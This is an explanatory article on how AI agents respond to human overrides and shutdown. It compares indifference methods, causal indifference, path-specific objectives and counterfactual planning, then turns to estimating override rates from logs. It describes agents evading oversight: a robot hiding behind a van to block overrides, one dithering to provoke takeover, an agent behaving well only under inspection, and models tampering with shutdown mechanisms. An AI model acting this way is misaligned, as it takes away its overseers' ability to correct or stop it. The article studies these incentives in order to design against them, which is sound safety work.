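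Leike and colleagues had suspected that an algorithm's response to overrides depends on whether it is off-policy, like Q-learning, and can learn about one policy while following another, or on-policy, like Sarsa. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning, so the response depends on the algorithm's objective instead.

Langlois and Everitt propose that the designer make this choice by deciding which action to log when an override occurs. Suppose the delivery robot starts to cross the road and the operator reverses it to the kerb. If the log records the action after modification, it shows that the robot reversed and reached the kerb, and Q-learning learns about reversing but not about the operator. If the log records the action before modification, it shows that the robot tried to cross and reached the kerb. Q-learning then learns that crossing sometimes ends at the kerb,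 just as it would learn the effects of an icy road. The override has become part of the transition function, and the algorithm will plan around it. An engineer could log overrides the first way and slipping wheels the second way, so that the agent plans around ice but not around the operator.

An override can be modelled as a state transition only if it depends on what the policy does in the current state, because a transition function takes only a state and an action. This covers an operator who steps in because the robot has started to roll at a busy kerb, but not one who steps in because of how the same policy drives at other crossings, whatever the log records. In a third test, where the supervisor did judge the policy by its behaviour elsewhere, the evolution strategy learned to behave well under inspection and differently otherwise.

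### What each choice costs at the crossing

An agent that ignores overrides has no reason to prepare for them. It won't slow down where a person may need to take over, or avoid positions that are hard to drive out of. Conrad and colleagues' drones collided more often after an override, and giving the controller information about the interruption helped most. Orseau and Armstrong see the same limit in their own approach. If a system is shut down for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, they want the agent both to accept this and to arrange its work so that the pause does little damage. They suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

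An agent that knows about overrides can prepare for them, but the same knowledge gives it reasons to avoid them. The robot could have two more ways to cross, each of which adds 0.5 to the cost and leaves $T$ unchanged. It can first pull in behind a parked van, which blocks the operator's view and prevents an override. Or it can start slowly, which gives the operator time to steer well and lowers the average cost after an override from 18 to 14.

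| Way of crossing | Expected cost, override as environment | Expected cost, override as action modification |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| Behind the van | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Slow start | 13.3 | 13.0 |

The robot that treats overrides as part of the environment hides behind the van, while the robot that treats them as modifications of its actions crosses as before. Neither picks the slow start, which the fleet's owner would presumably prefer because it has a lower cost than the plain crossing once overrides are included and leaves the operator in charge. Hiding behind the van saves 0.6 only under the robot's own cost function, which may leave out whatever the operator was trying to protect.

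Whether the robot has an incentive to avoid overrides or to seek them depends on τ. If the operator always finishes the crossing by hand, so that the cost after an override is 10, an override lowers the cost by 2.5. Crossing then costs 12 at λ = 0.2 and would cost 10 at λ = 1, so the robot gains by waiting in the road until somebody takes over. Under Orseau and Armstrong's definition, a safely interruptible agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. A pessimistic estimate of what the human will do strengthens the robot's incentive to avoid overrides.

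No simple rule separates sensible planning around overrides from evasion. Taking the underpass because operators often intervene at the crossing is sensible route planning, while hiding behind the van is evasion. The cost-to-go equation does not distinguish between them, because in both cases the robot prefers a path with a lower λ. The designer has to specify which influences on the operator the robot may use, and most proposed solutions try to do this.

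### Paying the agent back

One proposal keeps overrides in the model but cancels their effect on the agent's total. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the general form. If an agent changes at some point from reward $R$ to reward $R'$, it receives a one-off corrective reward at the change:

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R').$$

The first term is what the agent could still have expected under the old reward, and the second is what it expects under the new one. The agent expects the same total whether or not the reward changes, so before the change it has no reason to cause, prevent or exploit it.

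One example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Without a correction, it gives everybody a wristband, because that raises its expected reward from about 0.50 to 0.99 per visitor. If the correction comes between the two jobs, extra wristbands earn nothing, and the robot gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough.

In the crossing example, the robot would receive a credit after each override equal to its new cost minus the 12.5 it expected without one. Being held at the kerb costs 20, so the credit is 7.5. The detour earns a credit of 27.5. If the operator drives the robot to the far side, where the cost is only 10, the robot is charged 2.5, because otherwise it would still have a reason to provoke that kind of override. The average credit is 5.5. With credits included, crossing costs 12.5 whatever λ is, so the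 van no longer offers an advantage.

Giving the agent a constant reward for each override would be simpler. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that an agent that receives the same reward whenever some event happens behaves as if the event could never happen. But the proof assumes the agent can't change the event's probability, and a delivery robot can change λ by driving differently.

The credit has to use the agent's own estimates, even if the engineer has better ones, because otherwise the two sides don't cancel in the agent's calculation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, in which the credit for shutting down equals the value the agent would have expected once it had reached the button. The agent can then still gain by steering around the button, or by turning itself into an agent that has none. The paper suggests using the value the agent would expect if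 it avoided shutdown altogether. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the correction is also unstable, because an agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting it. They suggest shrinking the second term slightly, so that the agent gains slightly from keeping the correction.

The most serious objection for handovers is that the cancellation also removes the robot's reason to prepare for an override. The slow start reduces the loss from an override, but the credit shrinks by the same amount, so only the extra 0.5 affects the compensated robot's choice, and it doesn't start slowly. Carey and Everitt (2023) describe the general problem in *Human Control*. An agent with this kind of indifference has no incentive to maintain equipment that only matters during a shutdown, to make sure it receives the right instruction, or to avoid building helpers that can't be shut down. For the delivery robot,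 that equipment would include the operator's video link.

### Preparing for an override without influencing it

Carey and Everitt describe an improved version called causal indifference. The agent evaluates its plans as if someone had set the human's instruction from outside, whatever the agent does. This gives it a reason to prepare for each possible instruction but no reason to influence which one the human gives.

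At the crossing, this means holding λ at 0.2 in the calculation for every way of crossing, while τ still depends on what the robot does. The plain crossing still costs 13.6. The van costs 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 18 + 0.5 = 14.1, because the robot gets no benefit from the blocked view. The slow start costs 13.3, so the robot chooses it.

The general method behind this is the path-specific objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes parts of the environment as delicate when it is hard to specify a reward for them and an agent that deliberately influences them can easily do harm. The paper's example is a user's political beliefs, and an operator's decision to step in seems to fit as well. An agent has an incentive to control a delicate part if a causal path runs from its action through that part to its reward. The method cuts this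 path by scoring each action as if the delicate part took the value it would have had under some default action, so that only effects reaching the reward by other routes count.

In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its options as if the person will stay put, so pushing them adds nothing to the score, and the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent does take the short path. A delivery robot should likewise respond to overrides when they happen but not try to bring them about.

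Removing the incentive is not enough if the delicate part changes easily by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested a path-specific objective in a simulated recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Their method needs what they call stability, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they say this is hard to prove. An operator's attention may well be unstable, since a robot that drives without incident for weeks could make its operator less attentive even if it has no incentive to do so.

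The method also needs a causal model and a default action. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effects it relies on, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. In the delivery example, a strict version would also hold λ at 0.2 in the underpass, where no operator has ever intervened. The engineer would have to guess what an override there would look like, and the robot would lose accurate information about the route. The engineer could exempt the underpass, but that requires the judgement about acceptable influence that the method was meant to replace.

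Another weakness appears when the robot can influence τ. Suppose it darts far enough into the road that the operator's only sensible move is to finish the crossing. Every override then ends on the far side at a cost of 10, so crossing has an expected cost of 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 12, which is lower than the cost of the slow start. Without changing λ, the robot has left the operator with one sensible option by changing τ, which is also how preparation lowered the expected cost.

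It would help if the agent were what Carey and Everitt call "shutdown instructable". Such an agent obeys a request to shut down, makes sure that the human requests a shutdown whenever one is needed, and is cautious, meaning that shutting it down at any time does no harm on balance. They add the last condition because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable, and then even an attentive human would have no reason to stop it. A robot in the middle of the road with one way out fails this condition. They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions is beneficial to the human in expectation. However, this requires constant supervision, and causal indifference doesn't satisfy the second condition, because it gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed. For example, a robot whose plans take λ as given gains nothing by sending the operator a clear picture of the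 traffic.

### Planning in a model that leaves the button out

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) changes the agent's planner, giving it two world models. The learning world represents the real one, in which pressing a stop button makes the agent do nothing from then on. The planning world is a copy in which the button has no effect on the agent. At each step, the agent works out the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real one. Since pressing the button changes nothing in the planning world, the agent has no direct incentive to prevent it.

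For the delivery robot, this gives the same figures as action modification: 12.5 for the plain crossing and 13.0 for the van and the slow start. It also has the same weakness, since a planner that leaves out the override can't prepare for it. One practical advantage over relying on the quirks of Q-learning is that the designer can see what the model leaves out, and can leave out the operator but keep the ice.

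Holtman distinguishes two agents to answer the objection that a clever enough agent will eventually remove the button because it can keep the agent from its reward. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and the button is harmless there. The real agent copies that agent's actions, so if it maximises anything, it maximises how faithfully it copies them. This seems right for a system built that way. The argument applies less well to a system that learns its behaviour as a whole, because nothing then guarantees that its actions come from the edited model.

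Holtman acknowledges that the agent still has some incentives to interfere with the button. An agent that wants paperclips could plan to threaten people into making them, and threats work better if the agent first blocks access to the button. That incentive disappears only if, in the planning world, people always reach the button before the agent can block it. The agent might also take the button apart for scrap metal. Holtman's engineering solution is to put the equipment far away and give the agent metal nearby that is easier to get.

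In earlier simulations of a related design, people in the planning world attacked the agent because their controls didn't work, which affected the real agent's behaviour in odd ways. A planning model detailed enough to include the remote operator would likewise have to predict what that person does when the joystick stops working. Holtman concludes that no single mechanism removes all the risk and that powerful agents need several independent safeguards.

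### Recent theory and current guidance

How much of this protection an agent needs depends on how strong its reasons to avoid people are. For a delivery robot with a known cost function, the engineer can calculate that strength, as in the table above. For agents in general, much of the worry rests on arguments that almost any goal gives an agent reason to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges one well-known version, by Turner and colleagues, on the grounds that feasible technical solutions could defeat the argument and that what holds for most possible goals is little guide to how a particular agent will behave. However, *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of ordinary agent tasks into shutdown tests, cites direct evidence from the same year, in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

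*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) suggests that better reward design alone won't settle the matter. The paper considers agents that maximise the discounted sum of one reward, in a class of problems where they can, among other things, shut themselves down or rewrite their own reward. It proves that no single reward function meets all five of the corrigibility criteria it takes from Soares and colleagues across that class. A robot could still behave well at one crossing, but a designer who wants a general guarantee has to change something other than the reward, such as the planning model or the control equipment.

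Theorists also disagree about whether an agent should ever cause an intervention. One influential statement of the shutdown problem requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause it, because encouraging shutdown may be good when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. A robot whose brakes are failing should get the operator's attention. The dithering robot also gets the operator's attention, but the two cases differ in whether the operator would want to take over if they knew why the robot was asking.

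International safety guidance for AI agents from 2026 focuses more on control equipment than on incentives. It recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with these controls. Developers should build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, with steps between slowing an agent down and shutting it off. Whoever runs the agent's environment should be able to halt the agent and undo its effects. The EU's AI Act already requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or a similar procedure.

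Controls beyond the agent's reach would have kept the grid-world agents from disabling their off switch. They wouldn't keep the delivery robot from parking behind a van, because the robot can do that without touching any control. Redirecting an agent or reversing its actions also requires more of the agent than stopping does, since a person can only redirect a robot if it is somewhere they can drive it out of. The most defensible design for the crossing is therefore probably one in which the override runs on separate equipment, the robot plans with τ to prepare for a takeover, and it treats λ as fixed when comparing ways of crossing. A separate rule would keep the robot out of positions that leave the operator only one way to go.

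## Estimating how often people override and where they take the system

To plan around its operator, the delivery robot needs values for λ and τ, which engineers have to estimate from records of past crossings. Fifty crossings are enough for a usable estimate of λ. The estimate of τ will be much less reliable, because only the crossings with an override show where operators take the robot.

### What to log

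Each time the robot attempts an action under supervision, it should log four things:

- its state at the start, such as "at the near kerb in light traffic"
- the action it attempted, in this case crossing
- the moment of the override, if there was one, and where the robot was at that moment
- its state at handback

The log should also include attempts that nobody overrode, since λ is a share of all attempts. The logged action should be the one the robot attempted, before the operator changed it. In Langlois and Everitt's analysis, this choice makes an override part of the transition function.

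The formula for τ doesn't use the moment of override, but that moment helps explain the outcomes. An operator who stops the robot a metre from the near kerb will probably back it up, while one who steps in just before the far side will probably drive it on. If more robots start to end up at the near kerb, an engineer can check whether operators are stepping in earlier.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who shared a web browser with an AI agent, counts a handback if the agent takes at least one action after a human intervention. It defines an intervention as an unbroken run of steps in which the human is in control. Under this rule, a robot operator who drives all the way to the customer's door never hands back, so the log should record the door as the end state and add the cost of the drive. If the engineer dropped such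 trips, the longest overrides would disappear from the data.

Logging who the operator was is also useful. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype self-driving car, correlating each type of override with 11 features of the situation. No correlation was stronger than 0.4 for one driver, while the strongest for the other was −0.55. One feature was correlated with fewer overrides of a certain type by the first driver but more by the second, so a λ̂ averaged over both would describe neither driver.

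### Estimating the override probability

Suppose the log holds 50 attempts to cross and the operator overrode 10 of them. The estimate is the share of attempts with an override:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{k}{n} = \frac{10}{50} = 0.2.$$

With so few attempts, the true value could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

$$\frac{\hat\lambda + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat\lambda(1-\hat\lambda)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

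With $z = 1.96$, these intervals contain the true value in about 95% of samples. Here the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.33. The Wilson interval still works when overrides are very rare, unlike the simpler "estimate plus or minus two standard errors". If the operator had overridden none of the 50 crossings, the simpler interval would contain only zero, while the Wilson interval would run from 0 to about 0.07.

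Since crossing costs 12.5 + 5.5λ, the interval for λ corresponds to a cost between 13.1 and 14.3. Both ends are below the underpass's cost of 15, so if τ is right, 50 attempts are enough to choose the route. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not bias, and it is too narrow if overrides cluster because the operator watches some trips and not others.

Counting works for one crossing in one kind of traffic. But if the engineer separates three levels of traffic, good and poor visibility, and day and night, the same crossing becomes 12 states, with only about four attempts in each. The usual remedy is to fit a model that uses data from similar states to inform the estimate for each one. Basich and colleagues' 2022 system predicts the human's feedback from features of the situation using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

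Another option is to base the estimate on a theory of why people take over. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) models a driver's decision to take over as random, with a probability that depends on the type of incident ahead and on the driver's trust in the car, which changes over time. It predicts that takeovers are most likely when the incident involves a pedestrian, less likely for an obstacle, and least likely for a truck. Such a model can work with less data than a random forest, but only if the theory is roughly right.

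### Estimating the human transition function

Of the 10 overrides, five left the robot at the near kerb, four on the far side and one on the detour. Dividing by 10 gives τ̂ = 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the average cost after an override is 18, as in the earlier table.

Raw shares have an obvious flaw in a sample this small, which is that any outcome not yet seen gets a probability of zero. A Dirichlet prior corrects this by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. If $n_{s'}$ is the number of overrides that ended in $s'$, $K$ is the number of possible outcomes and α is the number of imaginary observations of each, then

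$$\hat\tau(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n_{s'} + \alpha}{\sum_{x} n_{x} + \alpha K}.$$

The uniform prior has α = 1. With three outcomes, the estimates become 6/13 for the kerb, 5/13 for the far side and 2/13 for the detour. The expected cost after an override is then

$$\frac{6 \times 20 + 5 \times 10 + 2 \times 40}{13} \approx 19.2,$$

and the cost of crossing rises from 13.6 to about 13.8.

The result depends on which outcomes the engineer lists. Adding "stuck in the road" gives it one imaginary observation at a cost of 60 and raises the expected cost after an override to 22.1. Including an outcome that was never observed is defensible, because the Wilson interval for the probability of something that happened in none of 10 cases still reaches 0.28. But with 20 possible outcomes, there would be 20 imaginary observations and only 10 real ones. A common compromise is to add a single imaginary override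 and divide it equally among the outcomes, which gives an expected cost of 19.3 with the four outcomes here.

Ten overrides give only an imprecise estimate of τ. One of them led to a detour, so the interval for the probability of a detour after an override runs from 0.02 to 0.40, which matters because a detour has a high cost. The average cost after an override has a standard error of about 2.9. Since an override happens in a fifth of crossings, this adds an error of about 0.6 to the estimated cost of crossing. The standard error of λ̂ is 0.057, which adds about 0.3. Estimating τ from these 50 crossings therefore adds nearly twice as much error as estimating λ from them.

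Together, the two errors make the choice of route less certain than it seemed. At λ = 0.33, the underpass becomes the better route once the cost after an override exceeds about 20, and the estimate with the uniform prior is already 19.2.

To see $m$ overrides, a fleet needs about $m/\lambda$ attempts. Fifty overrides take 250 crossings at λ = 0.2 and 1,000 at λ = 0.05. As the robot improves and operators step in less, data on τ arrive more slowly. For the average cost, this is less of a problem than it sounds, because a rarer override also matters less. With σ for the spread of costs after an override, the error that τ̂ adds to the cost of crossing after $n$ attempts is about

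$$\lambda \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\lambda}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{n}}.$$

If λ falls to a quarter of its old value, this error halves. The formula is less reliable for rare disasters. If one override in 50 leaves the robot in a dead end, there is an 82% chance that 10 overrides include no such case, and then neither τ̂ nor its standard error reflects the risk.

### Three ways to get τ

Counting is the simplest way to estimate τ, but an engineer can also model what the operator does during an override or how the system moves while a person controls it.

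| Method | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count the outcomes | Handback states from many overrides of the same action in the same state | Most states have too few overrides |
| Fit a human policy and pass it through the dynamics | The operator's commands during overrides, and a model of what each command does | Errors build up over a long drive |
| Learn the dynamics under human control | Step-by-step records of manual driving, including when the operator hands back | Ordinary manual driving may differ from driving after an override |

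Counting includes everything operators do, even actions the planner doesn't have, such as asking a passer-by to lift the robot over a kerb. However, counts from one state can't be used to estimate what happens in another, so ten overrides at one crossing don't help with the next unless the engineer treats the two as the same state.

A human policy uses more of the data from each override. If an override lasts 12 steps, the log contains 12 examples of what the operator did in a given situation, so 10 overrides give 120 examples. The engineer can also pool data on operators' habits across crossings while keeping a separate model of each road. But small mistakes accumulate. If mistakes are independent, a policy that predicts each command correctly 90% of the time gets a whole sequence of 10 right only 35% of the time. τ̂ is usually more accurate than this, because many different sequences end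 at the same kerb.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) fits human behaviour in this way for software, building simulated users of coding agents from recorded sessions. Its user study looks at when people push back, which includes correcting the agent, stopping it before it finishes and changing the approach because of what it did. Such a simulated user supplies only the policy, so to get τ an engineer would have to apply the user's edits to the code and record the code's state when the agent resumes.

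To learn the dynamics under human control, Fu and Topcu suggest either using prior knowledge or running experiments that try each action in each state often enough. In their robot-arm example, a human operator succeeds with 75% of large objects. Measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes about 290 attempts, for one action in one kind of state. The learned dynamics cover only what each command does, so the engineer still needs a policy describing which commands the operator will choose.

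There is a cheaper version that ignores the commands and records only how the system moves while a person drives. Let $P_H(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the system goes from $x$ to $y$ in one step under human control, and $h(y)$ the probability that the operator hands back control on reaching $y$. If the operator is in control at $x$, the probability that the handback eventually happens at $s'$ is

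$$g(s' \mid x) = \sum_y P_H(y \mid x)\,\Big(h(y)\,[y = s'] + \big(1-h(y)\big)\,g(s' \mid y)\Big).$$

Each term covers one possible next state, in which the operator either releases control or keeps driving. Averaging $g$ over the places where operators take over gives τ.

Suppose that at each step with the robot in the road, the operator waits with probability 0.2, backs up to the kerb with probability 0.4, drives across with probability 0.32 and takes the detour with probability 0.08. The operator hands back control as soon as the robot is off the road. The chance of ending at the kerb is 0.4 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5, and the chances for the far side and the detour are 0.4 and 0.1, the same τ as before. An operator who waits with probability 0.6 and takes each of the other actions with half the original probability also has this τ, but their overrides last 2.5 steps on average instead of 1.25.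 Counting only handback states would not reveal this difference, even though the robot spends twice as long in the road.

This method can use any manual driving, including trips that didn't begin with an override, such as an operator driving a robot out of the depot. It therefore has the most data to draw on, but that data is also the least relevant, because people who take over in a hurry may drive differently from people who planned to drive. For a new fleet, it is probably sensible to start with manual driving data and give override records more weight as they accumulate.

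### What competence-aware systems learned

In 2020, Basich and colleagues tested learning from human feedback in simulation. Their campus robot carried packages past crosswalks with no, light or heavy traffic and through doors of three colours. Some crosswalks had better visibility than others, but the robot's model didn't include this. The meaning of a door's colour changed from building to building, so the robot had to learn from human feedback which doors it could open.

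The experiments measured "level-optimality", the share of states in which the agent chose the level of autonomy that would be optimal if it knew the human's feedback probabilities exactly. Each experiment was run 10 times.

- With one fixed delivery, the robot reached almost 100% of the states it could still enter by episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals. Across all states it stayed at about 90%, because it had stopped visiting many of them.
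- With random deliveries, it reached almost 100% across the whole campus by episode 450, after about 375 signals.
- In the obstacle-passing task, the car reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 signals, most of them from the first 20 episodes.

These signals include approvals and refusals as well as overrides, so the numbers don't show how much the agent could have learned about τ. The share of actions at each level in the fixed delivery gives a better idea:

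| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Agent asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

A person can override the robot only while supervising it. At episode 25, people supervised half of the robot's actions. By episode 100 they supervised none, so the robot could no longer learn where people take it after an override. It still saw people perform some actions from the start when asked, but these were not overrides.

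In the 2022 experiments, Basich and colleagues simulated a car navigating a map modelled on Amherst, Massachusetts. The car started with no information about how the human would respond. The simulated humans followed fixed rules, such as overriding a left turn when something blocked the view and a pedestrian was present. Three followed their rules in 80%, 90% or 100% of cases, and a fourth started at 60% and improved by 10 percentage points per episode. When they didn't follow their rules, they gave random feedback.

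On a fixed route, the car needed fewer than 40 signals to do much better than a car without a model of its competence. In all four cases it eventually chose the right level in every state it could reach, though the human who was consistent 80% of the time had to give roughly twice as many signals. In a new version of the obstacle-passing task, the car needed slightly more than 100 signals.

These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn λ from a modest amount of feedback, at least from people who follow simple rules, but they provide little evidence about τ. In the navigation task, the researchers gave each override a fixed cost of 10 because they assumed the human then completes the intended action. In the obstacle task, they assumed a human who drives always finishes the manoeuvre successfully, without handing back control partway. At the crossing, the same assumption would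 put every overridden robot on the far side, at a cost of 10 instead of 18.

The convergence proofs have the same gap. Both papers say that τ is unknown in advance and that the agent must estimate it from data. The proofs show that the estimated feedback profile approaches the true one if the agent keeps receiving feedback for every action in every state, and that the agent ends up at the best level of autonomy. But they define the best level as the one with the lowest cost given perfect knowledge of λ. That cost also depends on τ, and no step shows that τ̂ converges, so the proofs in effect treat τ as known.

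Suppose the robot plans as if operators always finish the crossing, when they actually always send it on the detour. With λ = 0.2, it calculates a cost of 12 for crossing, so it chooses that over the underpass, which costs 15. The true cost of crossing is 18. Further feedback would make λ̂ more accurate, but the robot would still choose the wrong route.

Extending the proofs to τ looks possible. If operators behave consistently and keep overriding an action in a state, the counts of handback states converge for the same reason that the counts of feedback signals do. If they never override it, its τ has no effect on supervised operation. The rule for when to stop exploring is harder to extend. In the 2022 version, the agent stops trying new levels once another feedback signal would no longer be expected to improve its choice. This calculation includes the override signal but not where the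 human took the system, so an agent could stop with a precise λ̂ and a τ̂ based on a handful of overrides. To avoid this, the rule would also have to account for what the agent can still learn about where overrides lead.

### How often people step in with current agents

The largest records of people interrupting agents now come from software. For their dataset CowCorpus, Huq and colleagues asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each, half from a standard benchmark and half of their own choice. An agent in the browser proposed each step, and the participant could let it continue, pause it or take over. The 400 resulting trajectories show four styles of intervention:

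| Style | When the person steps in | How often control returns to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, usually late in the task | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often, fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Usually |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | Few interventions to measure |

The handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent acts again, determines whether a one-step τ is a good model. After a collaborative user intervenes, the agent usually carries on from the new state, as one-step τ assumes. A takeover user often finishes the task, and the agent's cost-to-go from that state is then irrelevant. Because the styles are based on only 20 people in four groups, they are more a useful description than an established typology.

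The share of steps that participants took themselves is uncertain. The paper's introduction reports 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, which would make the human share 35%, but the paper's averages per task imply only about 500 human steps, or 16%.

Huq and colleagues also trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the person would intervene. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points compared with the same models before fine-tuning. But the best fine-tuned model was only as accurate as a rule that never predicts an intervention. People intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps, so that rule is right at 85.3% of them. The model correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms.

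A planner needs λ as a probability, so calibration is a more useful test of an estimate than accuracy. It would be more useful to check whether people intervene at about 30% of the steps to which the model gives a 30% chance. A model that gave every step a 15% chance would be right on average without ever predicting an intervention. The fine-tuned models still had some practical value. When the agent asked for help only at steps where the model expected an intervention, its average user rating was 36.8% higher than the earlier agent's. The comparison involved 16 people, 12 of whom had never used the earlier agent.

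The participants' agent ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so people would probably correct a current agent less often on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has newer and much larger data from Claude Code, its coding agent. People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. The more experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action in advance and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

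This fits the competence-aware model, in which λ depends on the level of autonomy. It also means that a λ̂ estimated from new users would be too low for experienced users, even though they trust the agent more. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar overall rate in independent data, with interruptions in 4.5% of turns. They collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents from developers who had agreed to share them.

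Most interruptions of a coding agent are not overrides in the sense used here. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, and the most common were these:

- to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%)
- because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%)
- because the person had enough help to continue alone (7%)
- to take the next step in person, such as testing or deploying the code (7%)
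- to change the requirements (5%)

When someone stops the agent and types a correction, they combine a shutdown with advice, and the agent still makes the next change. Only the two reasons at 7% each clearly involve the person taking over the work. If those shares hold for experienced users, who interrupt in 9% of turns, then these users take over in a little more than 1% of turns. This estimate is rough because the list of reasons is incomplete and people may also edit the code while correcting the agent. Still, using 9% as λ could overstate the override probability several times over.

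Claude Code's default has also changed since Anthropic collected these data. According to *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since 14 August 2026 new sessions on most plans have by default used an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action. New users now start out supervising the agent much as only experienced users did before, so the gap between 5% and 9% may no longer exist.

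### Where the system ends up

These records show whether people step in, and the web data also show whether they give control back. Neither the web study nor Anthropic's measures the state people leave behind. The SWE-chat data come closest, because they link each session to the code the developer finally saved and record who wrote each line. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into the saved version, and that developers chose not to keep most of the rest.

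That measures the resulting state, but it covers all sessions, with and without interruptions. To estimate τ, a researcher would need to compare the code at the moment of an interruption with the code when the agent next acts. The SWE-chat logs seem detailed enough for this. The states would have to be coarse categories, such as "agent's change kept", "agent's change undone" and "rewritten by hand", because no two repositories are in exactly the same state.

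*SWE-Touch* (2026) measures how well an agent copes with an unplanned state. Its benchmark changes the code while an agent is working, tells the agent that the user made the change, and tests whether the agent can still finish the repair. The edits are synthetic, and the main test uses edits that conflict with the task, so their frequencies can't be used as estimates of τ. The benchmark could help estimate the cost-to-go after an override, which the crossing example assumes.

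The state after an intervention may also be hard to identify. Yan (2026, *Losing and Reclaiming Control*) found in 30 incidents with coding agents that stopping the agent often prevented its next step but did not leave the system in a state the person could trust.

A car's state is easier to measure, but the available figures can still describe the driver instead of the car. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds a transition model by counting how users moved between normal, alert and takeover states from one highway scene to the next. Of the 57 users who were alert in the first scene, 25 had moved to takeover in the second (43.9%, with a Wilson interval of about 32% to 57%). Of the users already in takeover, 83.3% stayed there from the first scene to the second and 76.3% from the second to the third. These figures could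 help estimate λ and the chance of a handback, but they don't include the car's lane or speed.

A driving simulator could measure τ for a car directly, since it can record position, speed and braking throughout a takeover. The researcher would have to save the values at handback, when the agent's plan resumes. A driver might brake from 100 to 60 kilometres an hour, drift half a metre towards the verge and let go while the car is still swerving. The time drivers need to regain stable control therefore matters mainly in comparison with how long they keep control. If they usually hand back before the car has settled, τ has to include unsettled states, and the agent needs a plan for them.

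Summary statistics from such an experiment could also mislead. If half the drivers swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, their average lane position is straight ahead, where the obstacle is. Likewise, at the crossing, the average of the near kerb and the far side is the middle of the road. A planner needs the whole distribution of handback states for drivers who took over on their own initiative. Drivers who respond to a request from the car have been warned, and the car may be in less trouble when they start.

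## Why the estimate of the human goes wrong and how to tell

Ten overrides give only a rough τ̂, but chance alone seldom makes it badly wrong. From the delivery robot's log, the engineer estimated a probability of 0.5 for the near kerb, 0.4 for the far side and 0.1 for the detour. Suppose the current operators leave the robot at the near kerb with probability 0.3, on the far side with 0.1 and on the detour with 0.6, which would make the underpass the better route. Only about one in 600 logs of ten overrides by these operators would contain at most one detour. If τ̂ is this far off, the log probably reflects different circumstances from those the robot now meets, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. Such a gap can have several causes, which need different repairs.

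### Features the agent does not represent

An operator may react to something that the robot's state leaves out. Suppose a van blocked the view up the road in 10 of the 50 logged crossings, and the operator overrode 8 of those but only 2 of the other 40. The robot has no variable for visibility, so it records 10 overrides in 50 identical situations and estimates λ at 0.2. That estimate is wrong in both cases, because the true value is nearer 0.8 with the van there and 0.05 without it.

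This operator looks inconsistent to the robot. Basich and colleagues give a test for this in their paper on improving competence. They assume that the human is "ε-consistent", meaning that for the same state, action and level of autonomy, the human gives the same feedback with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. A state is "indiscriminate" if, for some action, the agent can't predict any signal with confidence above 1 − δ, where the designer chooses a δ larger than ε. At the crossing, the most likely response is no signal, with an estimated probability of 0.8, so the near kerb is indiscriminate if the designer requires 95% confidence.

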